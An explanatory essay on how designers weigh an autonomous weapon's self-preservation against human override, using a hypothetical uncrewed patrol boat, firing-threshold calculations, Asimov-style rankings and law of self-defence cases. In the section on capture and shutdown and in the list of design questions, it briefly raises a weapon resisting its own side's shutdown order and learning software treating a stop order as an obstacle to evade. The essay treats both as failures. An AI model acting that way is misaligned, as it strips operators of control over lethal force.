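# Designing override and self-preservation rules for autonomous weapons

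## What self-preservation and override mean in an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by a human operator, the person who supervises it during a mission and can send it orders. Unlike a soldier, who has an instinct for survival and can plead self-defence afterwards, the weapon has only the rules people put into it. Its designers therefore have to decide how far it should go to avoid its own destruction (self-preservation) and which human orders can stop it, release it or make it accept destruction (override). These decisions are hard to separate because a weapon that protects itself by force may open fire without being ordered to, and an order to hold fire may lead to the weapon's destruction.

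The definition above follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Pentagon's policy directive on these weapons. Other bodies use other wordings, and as late as March 2026 international forums had no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works by consensus under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted a characterisation in September 2026, as its chair reported at a preparatory session for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon still counted as autonomous if a human had set the parameters of its targets beforehand. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

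Some people would rather not call these weapons "autonomous". In *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, the Royal Air Force officer Edwards argues that an autonomous thing sets its own rules, so a machine that humans program and send on a mission is at most "highly automated". Edwards is probably right about the ordinary meaning, but the term has stuck. "Self-preservation" needs even more caution because it suggests an inner life, and a weapon has no desires. In a weapon, the term means any rule that makes the weapon act to avoid its own damage, capture or destruction.

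### What the human does after activation

The usual way to sort these weapons is by the part a human plays between activation and attack.

In a "human in the loop" arrangement, a human approves each attack. The Altius, a drone from the U.S. company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but its operator decides whether to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive that the law and policy site Just Security cites in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Used this way, the Altius is what the U.S. Department of Defense calls a semi-autonomous weapon, because it engages only the individual targets or specific groups an operator has selected. A change of policy could make much the same hardware an autonomous weapon under the department's definition.

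With a "human on the loop", the weapon picks targets and fires while a human watches and can intervene. Breaking Defense reports that the U.S. Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, often have a fully automated mode for salvos too large and fast for a person to handle. The operator switches this mode on, and the computer then handles the engagement. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a weapon as operator-supervised only if operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

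The remaining arrangement is "human out of the loop", where nobody intervenes after activation. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, so the capability predates most of the debate about it. Just Security also describes the V2U, a Russian munition that loiters over an area until it finds something to attack. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly select and strike targets without an operator.

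Real weapons shift between these arrangements. Just Security gives the example of a commander who approves a strike on a particular formation of tanks, which breaks up before the drones arrive. It's unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks, and if they do, it's hard to argue that a human selected those targets. Jamming can have a similar effect, because an operator who supervises a weapon over a network can't do so when the network fails, but the weapon may still have permission to fire.

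### The patrol boat

In a hypothetical case, an armed, uncrewed patrol boat is on station, and a remote operator supervises it over a radio link. The boat's sensors detect a small, unidentified craft 2,000 m away, closing at 20 m/s (about 39 knots). Unless either vessel changes course or speed, they will meet in 100 seconds.

The patrol boat has no crew, so losing it would kill nobody aboard. Nobody knows who is in the small craft, or whether it carries explosives or a fishing crew on the way home. The case is plausible, since Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

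The boat's category depends on what its operator has approved. An operator who looks at this craft and authorises an attack on it has selected a target. But if the operator set the boat that morning to fire on any fast craft that came close, the boat is an autonomous weapon, because the operator named only a class of targets, which doesn't count as a selected group under the U.S. Department of Defense's definitions.

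### Five meanings of self-preservation

People use "self-preservation" to mean at least five kinds of behaviour, which differ so much that a general argument for or against self-preservation is almost useless.

Avoiding hazards is routine engineering. The patrol boat should steer around rocks and keep enough fuel to get home, and an unarmed survey vessel needs the same software.

Evading attack means getting out of the way of a weapon without striking back. Edwards argues that such responses have to be automatic because remotely operated aircraft commonly have a delay of 1 to 5 seconds between operator and platform, whereas a platform facing a supersonic missile must react in milliseconds. At twice the speed of sound, roughly 680 m/s, a missile covers 0.7 to 3.4 km during that delay, so an evasive turn that waits for a human comes too late. Since a turn seldom hurts anybody, designers can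 treat automatic evasion as routine too. But the argument for instant reaction depends heavily on the missile's speed, and it is much weaker for the patrol boat. The small craft covers 100 m in five seconds, which leaves 95 seconds to respond.

Withdrawing means giving up the position, and perhaps the mission, to stay intact. The engineering is again ordinary, but the military problem is difficult. A boat that retreats from every fast dinghy can't guard its position, and an adversary would soon learn to use dinghies to move it around. A commander should decide how readily the boat withdraws and include this in the mission parameters, which are the limits humans set on such things as target types, area and duration.

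The serious dispute is over self-protective force, which the weapon uses against people or objects to save itself, as distinct from evading or withdrawing. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that armed robots need not have self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all". A robot can therefore hold fire while a target's identity is in doubt, and Arkin counts this among the main reasons to expect robots to behave better in war than frightened soldiers do.

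U.S. policy is more permissive. The Pentagon waives its special senior-level review for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, as long as they don't select people as targets. The policy researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that he objected to the word "defending", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could pass as protection for the drone. Weapons that target only equipment can also still kill people, since enemy tanks, as the outlet noted, tend to have people in them, as do small boats.

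Avoiding capture or shutdown covers two behaviours that should have separate names. The first is protecting the weapon from an enemy who tries to seize it, which is uncontroversial. Edwards cites the reported hijacking of a U.S. RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011 as evidence that aircraft dependent on radio links or satellite positioning are vulnerable to jamming and spoofing (the sending of false signals). The second is resisting a shutdown order from the weapon's own side. A designer who permitted this would have built a weapon its commanders couldn't control. In a single directive, the U.S. Department of Defense asks for safeguards against tampering and for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

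An autonomous weapon can, in principle, both resist capture and obey its operator's order to shut down. This is difficult to implement in software because a forged shutdown order and a genuine one can look the same until the weapon has checked where the order came from. If the check wrongly rejects genuine orders, a measure meant to prevent capture also prevents the operator from shutting the weapon down.

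### The three overrides

An override is a human order that changes what the weapon would otherwise do. Three kinds matter here:

- A stop override prevents or breaks off an attack the weapon would otherwise make.
- A fire override permits an attack the weapon's own limits forbid.
- A self-preservation override makes the weapon accept a risk of destruction its own rules would avoid.

Ordinary approval is none of these. When an operator approves an attack that already lies within the weapon's limits, nothing has been overridden.

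Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, designed the logic for firing and stopping in a prototype. Software called the governor checks each possible attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when and how its forces may use force. The governor then sets a variable called permission-to-fire to true or false, and an operator's override reverses the value.

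| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result | Kind of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | None | Weapon cannot fire | None |
| Do not fire | Yes | Weapon can fire | Fire override |
| May fire | None | Weapon can fire | None |
| May fire | Yes | Weapon cannot fire | Stop override |

Logicians call this an exclusive OR. Taken literally, it's a poor way to wire a stop button. Suppose the governor on the patrol boat has permitted fire, and the operator sets the override to prevent it. A few seconds later the small craft turns away and the governor withdraws permission. If the override is still set, it reverses that refusal and the boat can fire. Arkin and colleagues plainly didn't intend this, since their procedure lets one operator stop the weapon at once but requires two people to release it. Still, the example is a good reason to make the stop and fire overrides separate orders,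 with no shared switch.

The table omits the self-preservation override because it affects the risk to the weapon, not its permission to fire. Arkin describes something similar when he writes that a commanding officer could use robots "in a self-sacrificing manner". For example, the patrol boat's operator might order the boat to stay between the small craft and a crewed ship, even though its own rules would make it withdraw.

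If an autonomous boat's rules allow self-protective force once escape is impossible, an operator who forbids escape makes the boat more likely to fire, perhaps without meaning to. A careful design would require the operator to specify, when giving the order, whether the boat must also hold its fire.

### Deactivation and self-destruction

A stop override ends an attack but leaves the weapon able to make another. Deactivation ends the weapon's ability to attack without necessarily destroying it, and can happen by command or automatically. Self-destruction destroys the weapon, by command or when a set condition is met.

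The nearest legal definitions come from the CCW's rules on landmines, reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). A self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition, and a self-neutralization mechanism makes it inoperable. "Self-deactivating" is narrower and means that the munition becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out permanently. All three work automatically and give a human no way to intervene at a chosen moment, so timely deactivation needs a separate mention. The GGE on LAWS included it in the December 2025 draft, but joined it to the automatic mechanisms with "and/or". Under that wording, a weapon that nobody could switch off might have complied if its battery would eventually run out.

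Definitions written for mines also fit a boat badly. With a flat battery, the patrol boat can't aim or fire, but it is still afloat with ammunition aboard, and whoever reaches it first can tow it away. Self-destruction would keep it from an enemy, but the explosion could endanger anyone nearby, possibly including the fishing crew. It also reverses the usual meaning of self-preservation, since a rule against capture may require the boat to be destroyed.

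### What the boat's designers have to decide

Within those 100 seconds the boat will act on decisions that people made months or years earlier. Roughly in the order in which they come up, they are:

1. How much the boat's survival is worth against the lives of the people in the small craft, and against the mission.
2. Whether the boat may ever fire to save itself and, if so, what it must establish about the craft and try first.
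3. Which orders can stop the boat, release it or hold it in place, and who has the authority to give each.
4. How many of the 100 seconds the operator gets, and what the operator can see in that time.
5. What the boat does if the radio link drops when the craft is 1,000 m away.
6. If the boat's software learns from experience, how to keep it from learning that a stop order is an obstacle to get around.
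7. Which national rules the design has to meet, and what evidence would satisfy a reviewer that it meets them.
8. Which limits states have accepted internationally, and whether any of them bind the boat's owner.

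## How much weight to give the weapon's own survival

The patrol boat's designers must decide how much its survival is worth before they can decide when it may fire to save itself. Arkin argues that its survival may be worth very little, or nothing, and that civilians would be safer as a result.

### The case for a low weight

The argument has three steps:

1. An armed robot doesn't need to put its own survival first.
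2. It can therefore hold fire when it is unsure what a target is.
3. It will therefore kill fewer people by mistake than a soldier would.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin writes that a robot can follow a "first-do-no-harm" strategy and "truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant", which armies teach soldiers to do but some find hard in practice. In effect, this ranks civilian lives above the machine's survival. Arkin clearly favours that ranking, but he is describing what a robot could do, and somebody still has to choose the ranking and build it in.

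A robot needn't put its own survival first when deciding whether to use force, but it still needs some self-preservation. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, an essay mostly about hypothetical future AI agents, Fisher points out that a machine with no self-protection would suffer avoidable collisions and never go for repairs. The patrol boat's designers can still leave out any rule that lets it shoot just to protect itself.

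Holding fire when unsure is harder, because the software has to detect when its classification may be wrong. In *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) imagine a robot entering a building known to harbour terrorists, where a girl chasing a ball runs towards it. They think the robot may be less likely than a soldier to shoot her, because it wouldn't overreact out of fear. That seems right if the software recognises a child, or at least reports that it can't identify her. But the robot could still shoot her if its software confidently classed her as an attacker.

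People make this kind of error too. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew took for an attacking aircraft. Arkin attributes this partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. A machine wouldn't share the crew's stress, but it could still misidentify the aircraft.

To show that robots would kill fewer people by mistake, Arkin needs evidence of how often soldiers kill because they fear for their own lives, but he offers little. His main source is a 2006 U.S. Army Surgeon General's report on troops in Iraq. About 10% of them reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property, and angry soldiers were nearly twice as likely to do it. Arkin also lists eleven explanations for war crimes, including revenge, poor training and unclear orders, but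 fear for one's own life isn't among them. His evidence therefore supports building robots without anger much more strongly than it supports building them without self-preservation.

Fear may make soldiers shoot too soon, for example when a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint, but it may also stop them from shooting. Arkin also cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, which found that only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have long disputed those numbers, but if they are even roughly right, frightened soldiers often don't shoot at all.

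Giving less weight to a weapon's survival also won't prevent some mistakes, because they have nothing to do with self-preservation. Lin and colleagues cite one such case, in which a South African army semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding 14.

Arkin doesn't claim to have solved these problems. His laboratory's prototype was a proof of concept that ran only in simulation, and he expected robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily". He opposed an outright ban as premature but supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. In a 2017 paper for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he estimated that battlefield use was likely "a decade or two away". Giving little weight to the weapon's survival removes one reason it might shoot the wrong people, but it could still mistake a fishing crew for an attacking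 one until software can reliably tell them apart.

### Asimov's ranking and a military one

The most famous ranking of a robot's survival against other things comes from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, to let a human come to harm. The Second Law tells it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law tells it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. (Asimov later added a law to protect humanity as a whole.)

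Lin and colleagues contrast Arkin's proposal with Asimov's Third Law, which lets a robot defend itself as long as it harms no human and disobeys no order. Arkin would let designers leave self-defence out altogether. Under the Third Law, the patrol boat could speed away from the small craft but could never shoot at the people in it.

No military could adopt these laws as they stand. The First Law would stop an armed boat from ever firing on a crewed vessel, even one that was attacking a hospital ship. The Second Law is nearly as bad, because it requires obedience to humans in general, and the enemy's sailors are human. Lin and colleagues don't draw up a replacement, but one that fits their discussion might look like this:

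| Priority | Asimov | A military ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm no human | Attack only what the law of war and the rules of engagement allow |
| 2 | Obey humans | Obey lawful orders from people with the authority to give them |
| 3 | Preserve the robot | Protect friendly forces and carry out the mission |
| 4 | | Preserve the weapon |

Self-preservation comes last in both columns, but Asimov's robot may never harm anyone to save itself, while the military ranking allows self-protective force whenever the three higher priorities permit it. Putting survival last therefore doesn't by itself produce the restraint Arkin wants.

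A strict ranking also fails when the facts are uncertain. If avoiding civilian deaths always came first, the boat could never fire, because there is always some chance that the people in the small craft are civilians. Lin and colleagues find a similar problem in the rules of engagement, which require forces to minimise collateral damage but don't specify how much is too much. For example, the rules don't specify whether a robot may kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians will die as well, or whether $10 million of unnecessary damage is acceptable. A soldier uses judgement in such cases, but a robot may need specific numbers.

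Fisher replaces Asimov's ranking with a weighted sum. The machine takes the expected harm to people's health, to society's well-being (which includes property) and to its own "mind", multiplies each by a weight its designers choose, and adds the results. The machine's body has no separate term and presumably counts as property. Fisher argues that if the designers give harm to humans enough weight, the machine will not normally kill someone to defend itself.

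Researchers in Bristol have programmed two small humanoid robots with an interpretation of Asimov's laws, according to UNODA. A separate layer of software predicts the consequences of each planned action, checks them against ethical rules and can suggest a better action. The test covered self-preservation, obedience and human safety, so software can evidently apply a ranking of this kind in a laboratory, but this doesn't settle how to choose the weights for a boat at sea.

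### A threshold for firing

Suppose the patrol boat can only fire or hold fire. Let *p* be the probability that the small craft is hostile and will destroy the boat unless the boat fires. Let *V* be the weight the designers put on losing the boat, and *L* the weight they put on wrongly killing the people in the small craft.

If the boat holds fire, it is lost when the craft is hostile, so the expected cost is *pV*. If the boat fires, it kills innocent people when the craft is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. Firing is the less costly choice only if

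*pV* > (1 − *p*)*L*

which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *V*).

| Weight on the boat | Threshold for *p* | When the boat fires to save itself |
|---|---|---|
| *V* = *L* | 0.5 | Whenever the craft is more likely hostile than not |
| *V* = *L*/9 | 0.9 | When the odds are better than 9 to 1 |
| *V* = *L*/99 | 0.99 | When the odds are better than 99 to 1 |
| *V* = 0 | 1 | Never, since *p* can't exceed 1 |

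A weight of *L*/9 means the designers regard nine lost boats as equal to one crew wrongly killed. It also means that one in ten of the craft that only just cross the threshold is innocent. That seems far too many deaths for the sake of an uncrewed boat, so *V* should probably be well below a ninth of *L*. Arkin says robots may not need self-preservation at all, which in effect allows *V* to be zero.

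A low weight also gives some protection against overconfident software. Suppose the software assigns each craft in a group a 0.95 probability of being hostile, but only 80% of them are. With *V* at *L*/9, the boat fires on all of them and 20 of every 100 attacks kill innocent people, whereas with *V* at *L*/99 it fires on none. But if the software is overconfident enough to assign a probability of 0.999, the boat fires at either weight.

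The model is very simple, and some of what it leaves out matters more than the exact value of *V*.

The boat can turn away instead of firing or sitting still. If turning away would save it 80% of the time, the expected loss from holding fire falls by 80%, and the threshold with *V* at *L*/9 rises from 0.9 to about 0.98. Firing may also fail to stop the craft, which raises the threshold further.

The boat can also wait for better information. At 2,000 m its sensors may show almost nothing about the small craft, but 50 seconds later the craft is 1,000 m away and a camera may be able to pick out fishing nets or a gun. The model treats *p* as fixed, although in practice it changes as the craft approaches. A low weight on survival probably helps most here, because designers who care little about losing the boat can let the craft come much closer before the boat has to do anything irreversible.

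The model also gives no weight to the deaths of a hostile crew. If the designers give those deaths a weight *H*, firing requires *pV* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *pH*. When *H* is at least as large as *V*, this condition cannot be met, even when *p* = 1. Anyone who values any human life, even an attacker's, above an empty boat should therefore reject firing only to save the boat.

Finally, the model leaves out anyone the boat is protecting, anything an enemy could learn by capturing it, and how an enemy might adapt to the boat's rules. A calculation that favours attacking also doesn't make the attack lawful, because the law of self-defence sets separate tests.

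### Objections to a low weight

#### The machine is expensive

Lin and colleagues say a military robot can cost from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and ask whether it's practical to leave such an investment undefended. The robot's price affects the threshold less than one might expect. Suppose a navy values the boat at $2 million and the wrongful death of a three-person crew at $30 million. These figures are invented, and many people would refuse to put a dollar value on the deaths. With them, the threshold is 30/32, or about 0.94. It would drop to 0.5 if the boat were worth $30 million.

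In Lin and colleagues' example, a civilian threatens to destroy a robot. The threat is certain, so *L* drops out and the only question is whether *V* exceeds *H*, that is, whether the machine is worth more than the person. Most people would say no, at least if they had to answer in those terms. The cost of a robot is a good reason to give it armour, speed and a loudspeaker. Fisher's economic case for self-preservation, that careless loss wastes resources, supports the same measures.

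#### The machine guards people

If the patrol boat screens a crewed ship, its loss could lead to sailors' deaths. This objection is correct, but it's a reason to give weight to the sailors rather than the boat. Designers should enter the ship's safety separately and tie any permission to fire to a threat against the ship. If they raise *V* instead, the higher weight will still apply when the boat is guarding empty water.

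#### Capture may reveal secrets

An enemy usually has to damage a tank or an aircraft badly to capture it, but Lin and colleagues warn that a robot may be easy to trap and recover intact. The enemy could then take it apart to learn how it works, or reprogram it and send it back. They suggest that self-defence may help prevent this, and that designers may need to balance holding fire against avoiding damage and capture.

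But much of what an enemy would want is data, which the boat can erase without shooting anyone. Fisher separates an AI's mind, which is very valuable, from its body, which is worth much less, and notes that a backup can preserve the mind. With a backup at base, the owner loses little knowledge if the boat sinks, but the backup doesn't protect the data on a captured boat. The boat therefore needs a way to wipe its memory when capture looks likely. Lin and colleagues point out that an enemy could exploit an automatic "kill switch", and wiping the memory still leaves the hull, sensors and ammunition in enemy hands. Still, designers can make the compromise mostly by adjusting how readily the boat disables itself, while changing little about how readily it fires.

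#### Enemies can exploit restraint

An enemy who knows that the boat holds fire when in doubt can create doubt, for example by attacking in fishing boats. The threshold partly corrects for this. If one in 100 approaching fishing boats is hostile, *p* is low and the boat holds fire. If the tactic becomes common and 95 in 100 are hostile, *p* passes 0.9 and a boat with *V* at *L*/9 starts shooting. The crews of the five harmless boats then die because of the enemy's disguise, a bad outcome that the rule does account for.

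With *V* at zero, the boat never shoots to save itself, so an enemy can destroy one boat after another. This is a real drawback of Arkin's position. A rule based on danger to the ship being protected covers the most serious cases, and a commander who keeps losing boats can pull them back, send faster ones or replace them with a crewed vessel. The navy would still lose some empty boats. It may reasonably accept those losses on peacetime patrols near fishing grounds, but not in a war at sea with no civilian traffic for miles, where the first estimate of *p* would be much higher anyway.

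#### Expendable machines may make force easier to choose

Leaders who risk no crew may be quicker to send a boat, to put it somewhere provocative or to start a war. Lin and colleagues connect this worry to just-war theory, which treats war as a last resort because of the terrible harm it does. They reply that if it were wrong to make war less dangerous for one's own side, it would also be wrong to improve battlefield medicine, and in the extreme case armies should fight without armour. A country that gave up robots for this reason would also be at a disadvantage against countries that didn't.

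The reply shows that making war easier isn't enough to condemn a technology, but not that the effect is small. If robots halved mistaken killings per armed encounter but made encounters three times as common, total mistaken killings would rise by half. Arkin lists the lower threshold for war among the objections to his view and says he has answered it elsewhere. But he also says that his argument applies only once human restraint has failed and the fighting has begun, so it doesn't address whether robots would make fighting more common.

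Arkin lists heavy losses on one's own side as one cause of war crimes, because they lead soldiers to seek revenge. Losing an uncrewed boat should provoke less desire for revenge than losing a crew.

A higher *V* wouldn't remove the temptation to use force, which comes from having nobody aboard. A boat that shoots to save itself is still uncrewed, and it is more likely to start a fight by accident.

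#### Designers may not build the restraint

Designers may not choose a low weight, as assumed so far, and the software may not behave accordingly even if they do. In an early paper, *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, Arkin and Moshkina described an autonomous robot as one that decides for itself when to use lethal force, either to support a mission or "for the robot's own self-preservation". So even researchers who hoped to make robots more humane than soldiers thought such a robot might well use force to protect itself.

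Buyers may also be in a hurry. Lin and colleagues worried that deadlines set by the U.S. Congress would encourage poor design. Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. They add that teams now write programs with millions of lines of code, so no single person can predict with certainty what a given command will do. Arkin himself lists keeping a robot's behaviour within strict ethical limits among the "daunting problems remaining".

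UNODA describes two partial answers. Arkin's prototype governor checks each attack against the rules and also requires a positive obligation from a human commander before any attack. British researchers have used formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets a specification) to check that a program for uncrewed civil aircraft picks the most ethical plan available when fuel runs low or another aircraft strays into its path. This work makes it reasonable to think that engineers could build a weapon that won't fire to save itself, but a buyer still has to ask for one. The Pentagon's waiver for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels suggests that some buyers don't want one.

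### Survey evidence

There seems to be little evidence on what people think about robots that kill to preserve themselves. Moshkina and Arkin's 2007 online survey, reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, had 430 usable responses but no question about this. The omission is odd, given how the same laboratory had described autonomous robots earlier that year. The sample is also far from representative, because respondents volunteered, 89% were men and 54% had experience in robotics research.

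When asked whether fear might benefit a military robot, 36% of respondents agreed and 45% disagreed, so there was no consensus that a robot should be without it. Two-thirds wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and only 2% wanted lower ones. Respondents were doubtful about Arkin's central claim, since 67% saw the risk to civilian lives as a significant concern about robots in war, while 53% saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit. Most respondents (69%) thought robots would make wars easier to start, and 5% thought robots would make them harder to start.

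The answers also depended heavily on whether a question mentioned killing. Seventy-three percent of respondents accepted an autonomous robot as a sentry, which is roughly the patrol boat's job. Average acceptance fell to 33% for situations that involved taking human life. The situations differed in other ways too, so the wording may explain only part of the gap. Still, a navy with public support for putting an autonomous boat on guard duty shouldn't assume that the same people would let it kill a crew to save itself.

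## When the weapon may use force to protect itself

A navy that lets an uncrewed patrol boat fire to protect itself needs a legal ground for the shot. A sailor who shoots at an approaching craft can argue that they feared for their life. With nobody aboard, the navy has to argue instead that it was protecting the boat as property, the mission that depends on it, or people nearby.

Protecting people nearby is by far the strongest justification for an uncrewed boat to use force in its own defence. If a crewed ship lies behind the boat, the owner can claim to have defended the ship's crew, which is about as strong as a sailor's claim of self-defence. Protecting property is a far weaker justification, since many countries forbid killing merely to protect it. How well the boat's mission justifies force depends on what happens if the mission fails. Losing the only boat watching a channel for mines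 may endanger the next ship through, but losing one of twenty on routine patrol endangers nobody.

### Four grounds for opening fire

Lawyers separate four grounds for using force, although everyday talk of "self-defence" runs several of them together.

| Ground | What it protects | What triggers it | Use to an empty boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal self-defence | A person's own life, and usually other people's | An attack on a person, under way or about to happen | None, since the boat isn't a person |
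| Unit self-defence | A commander's own ship, aircraft or troops, and often friendly forces nearby | A hostile act or hostile intent | Doubtful unless people are also in danger |
| A state's self-defence | The state, including its forces abroad | An armed attack, under Article 51 of the UN Charter | Lawyers disagree |
| Attack in armed conflict | Nothing in particular | The presence of a lawful military target | Available against enemy craft, threatening or not |

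Unit self-defence and a state's self-defence overlap, and lawyers disagree about whether they are separate rights. In practice, a commander on the spot exercises unit self-defence within seconds, while a government may take days to decide how the state will respond.

In an armed conflict, a self-preservation rule would add little to what the patrol boat may lawfully attack. Leys points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that enemy fighters and their equipment are lawful targets. The boat could therefore fire on an enemy attack craft at 2,000 m, before the craft threatened anything, provided the boat followed the usual rules on sparing civilians. A fishing crew doesn't become a lawful target by coming too close, but a self-preservation rule might tempt designers to treat anything nearby as an enemy.

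The boat can't determine whether an armed conflict exists, since even governments disagree about this. According to Just Security, the United States observed a ceasefire with Iran in 2026 while enforcing a naval blockade, which is normally an act of war. A commander should therefore set the boat's legal status in the mission parameters, with peacetime as the default.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

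Rules of engagement usually let a unit defend itself against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against one's own forces, or against people or property that the rules name. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. Ramming the patrol boat would be a hostile act, and aiming a rocket launcher at it would be good evidence of hostile intent.

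The U.S. Navy claims the same immunity from foreign interference for its uncrewed craft as for its crewed ones. Lucianna Stamper, a U.S. Navy lawyer, argues in the Naval Law Review (2021) that both represent the state. On that view, an attack on an empty boat is an attack on the state's forces. The owner must still show that force was necessary, and Stamper thinks this depends heavily on the craft's importance. She cites a handbook on rules of engagement from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, written for any country to use. Even during an armed conflict, such rules generally limit deadly force in defence of property to special cases, such as "mission essential" equipment or a craft full of secret electronics.

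It's less clear whether a man who throws a tow rope over the boat has committed a hostile act. Stamper treats seizure like destruction, partly because a captor can study what it has taken, but she acknowledges that this is an assumption. A tow rope threatens nobody's life, so a navy would have trouble justifying a shot at the man holding it.

Intent is harder to establish than an act. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, U.S. warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The explosions were consistent with either a warning or an attack. The crew had been out of contact with their command for two days and thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, but as Leys tells it, the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to a launch because he didn't believe they were under attack.

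The patrol boat's software would have to judge from speed, heading and camera images. Khurana (2026) argues in *A void and a challenge* that armed forces are generally ill-equipped to apply their rules when the opponent wears no uniform and the surroundings seem harmless, a description that fits fishing grounds well.

A reasonable mistake may excuse a sailor, but it probably won't excuse the state. The International Court of Justice has treated the necessity of self-defence as an objective question, and Leys concludes that a state can't justify force against an attack that never happened by showing that it had good reason to expect one. If the boat kills a fishing crew on apparently excellent evidence, its owner has still broken the law. (Leys expects some states to blame a malfunction instead, and mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof that they pay compensation without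 accepting moral blame.)

A state that claims self-defence must also prove the facts. Leys gives the example of a Harpy drone that attacks a radar and destroys its own record of why it did so. The patrol boat's recordings could also be lost if it sinks, so it should send them ashore from the moment it detects the craft.

### What owners have done after losing uncrewed craft

In December 2016, China seized an underwater drone that a nearby U.S. survey ship was operating in the South China Sea. China said it had acted to protect passing ships and complained about U.S. military surveys in what it called its waters. The United States protested through diplomats, and China handed the drone back to a U.S. warship within days.

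In a more serious incident on 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a U.S. surveillance drone worth about $176 million. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, while Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. Accounts also differ on whether Iran gave a warning. Deeks and Anderson (2019) wrote that day in *Iran Shoots Down a U.S. Drone* that press reports gave no sign of one. But Iran told the UN that it had made repeated radio warnings and had acted under Article 51, according to Just Security's *Iran's Shifting Views on Self-Defense and 'Intraterritorial' Force*.

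Chesney (2019) recounts in *The Legal Context for CYBERCOM's Reported Operations Against Iran* that the United States nearly launched airstrikes in response to the downing of its drone, then called them off. It reportedly carried out a cyber operation instead. President Trump said the deaths he expected from the strikes "would not be proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". But in January 2020 the United States told the UN Security Council that the downing had been an armed attack, and listed it among its reasons for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

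Stamper cites two more incidents, in 2012 and earlier in June 2019, when Iran fired at U.S. drones and missed. The United States took no known military action after either. She also describes a war game in which U.S. military personnel had to respond to the loss of an aircraft. Every team approved strikes on the attacking country when a pilot had died, but none did when the aircraft was a drone.

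These examples are only indirect evidence about the patrol boat, because they concern what people chose to do after a loss, often with days to think. Still, it would be odd to build a boat that kills in 100 seconds for a reason its owner's officers and president rejected on reflection.

### Whether a state may kill to save an empty craft

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. Its drafters had no reason to consider uncrewed military craft. Stamper reviewed a Harvard collection of letters in which states justified self-defence to the Security Council between 1945 and 2018. States often cited destroyed property, but always together with a breach of their territory or a risk to life. On the American account, the Global Hawk incident involved neither.

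Much of the disagreement is about how serious an attack must be. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. The United States rejects this threshold and regards any unlawful use of force as enough. Deeks and Anderson thought most observers would say the downing of the Global Hawk justified only a response short of military force, but that U.S. government lawyers would probably accept a military response. In Just Security's *Top Expert Backgrounder on Aborted U.S. Strike and Cyber Operation Against Iran*, the law professor Michael Schmitt agreed that the case for self-defence was unclear except under the American interpretation.

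The main practical argument for the permissive view is deterrence. If attackers know that nobody will fight over uncrewed craft, they may keep destroying them. William Taft, a former State Department legal adviser, argued that states that had to wait for a grave attack before responding would eventually use much more force, although other scholars doubt that the historical record supports this. An article published by SPIL Mumbai, a student society for international law, is similarly permissive about responding to ships that ram others. Its test is serious injury, death or significant property damage, so property damage alone could justify an armed response.

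Heather Roff takes nearly the opposite position in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality* (2015). (*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when states may resort to force.) As Leys summarises her argument, a state that defends itself with autonomous weapons can never act proportionately, because machines can't die and so the state has less reason to stop fighting. Leys replies that Roff counts every foreseeable harm of a longer war, whereas the law compares the force and damage on each side. He is probably right about the law. He does adopt her narrower point that an attack on a machine alone damages only property. He thinks the law may require the weapon to hold its fire when an attack threatens no people and returning fire would endanger some.

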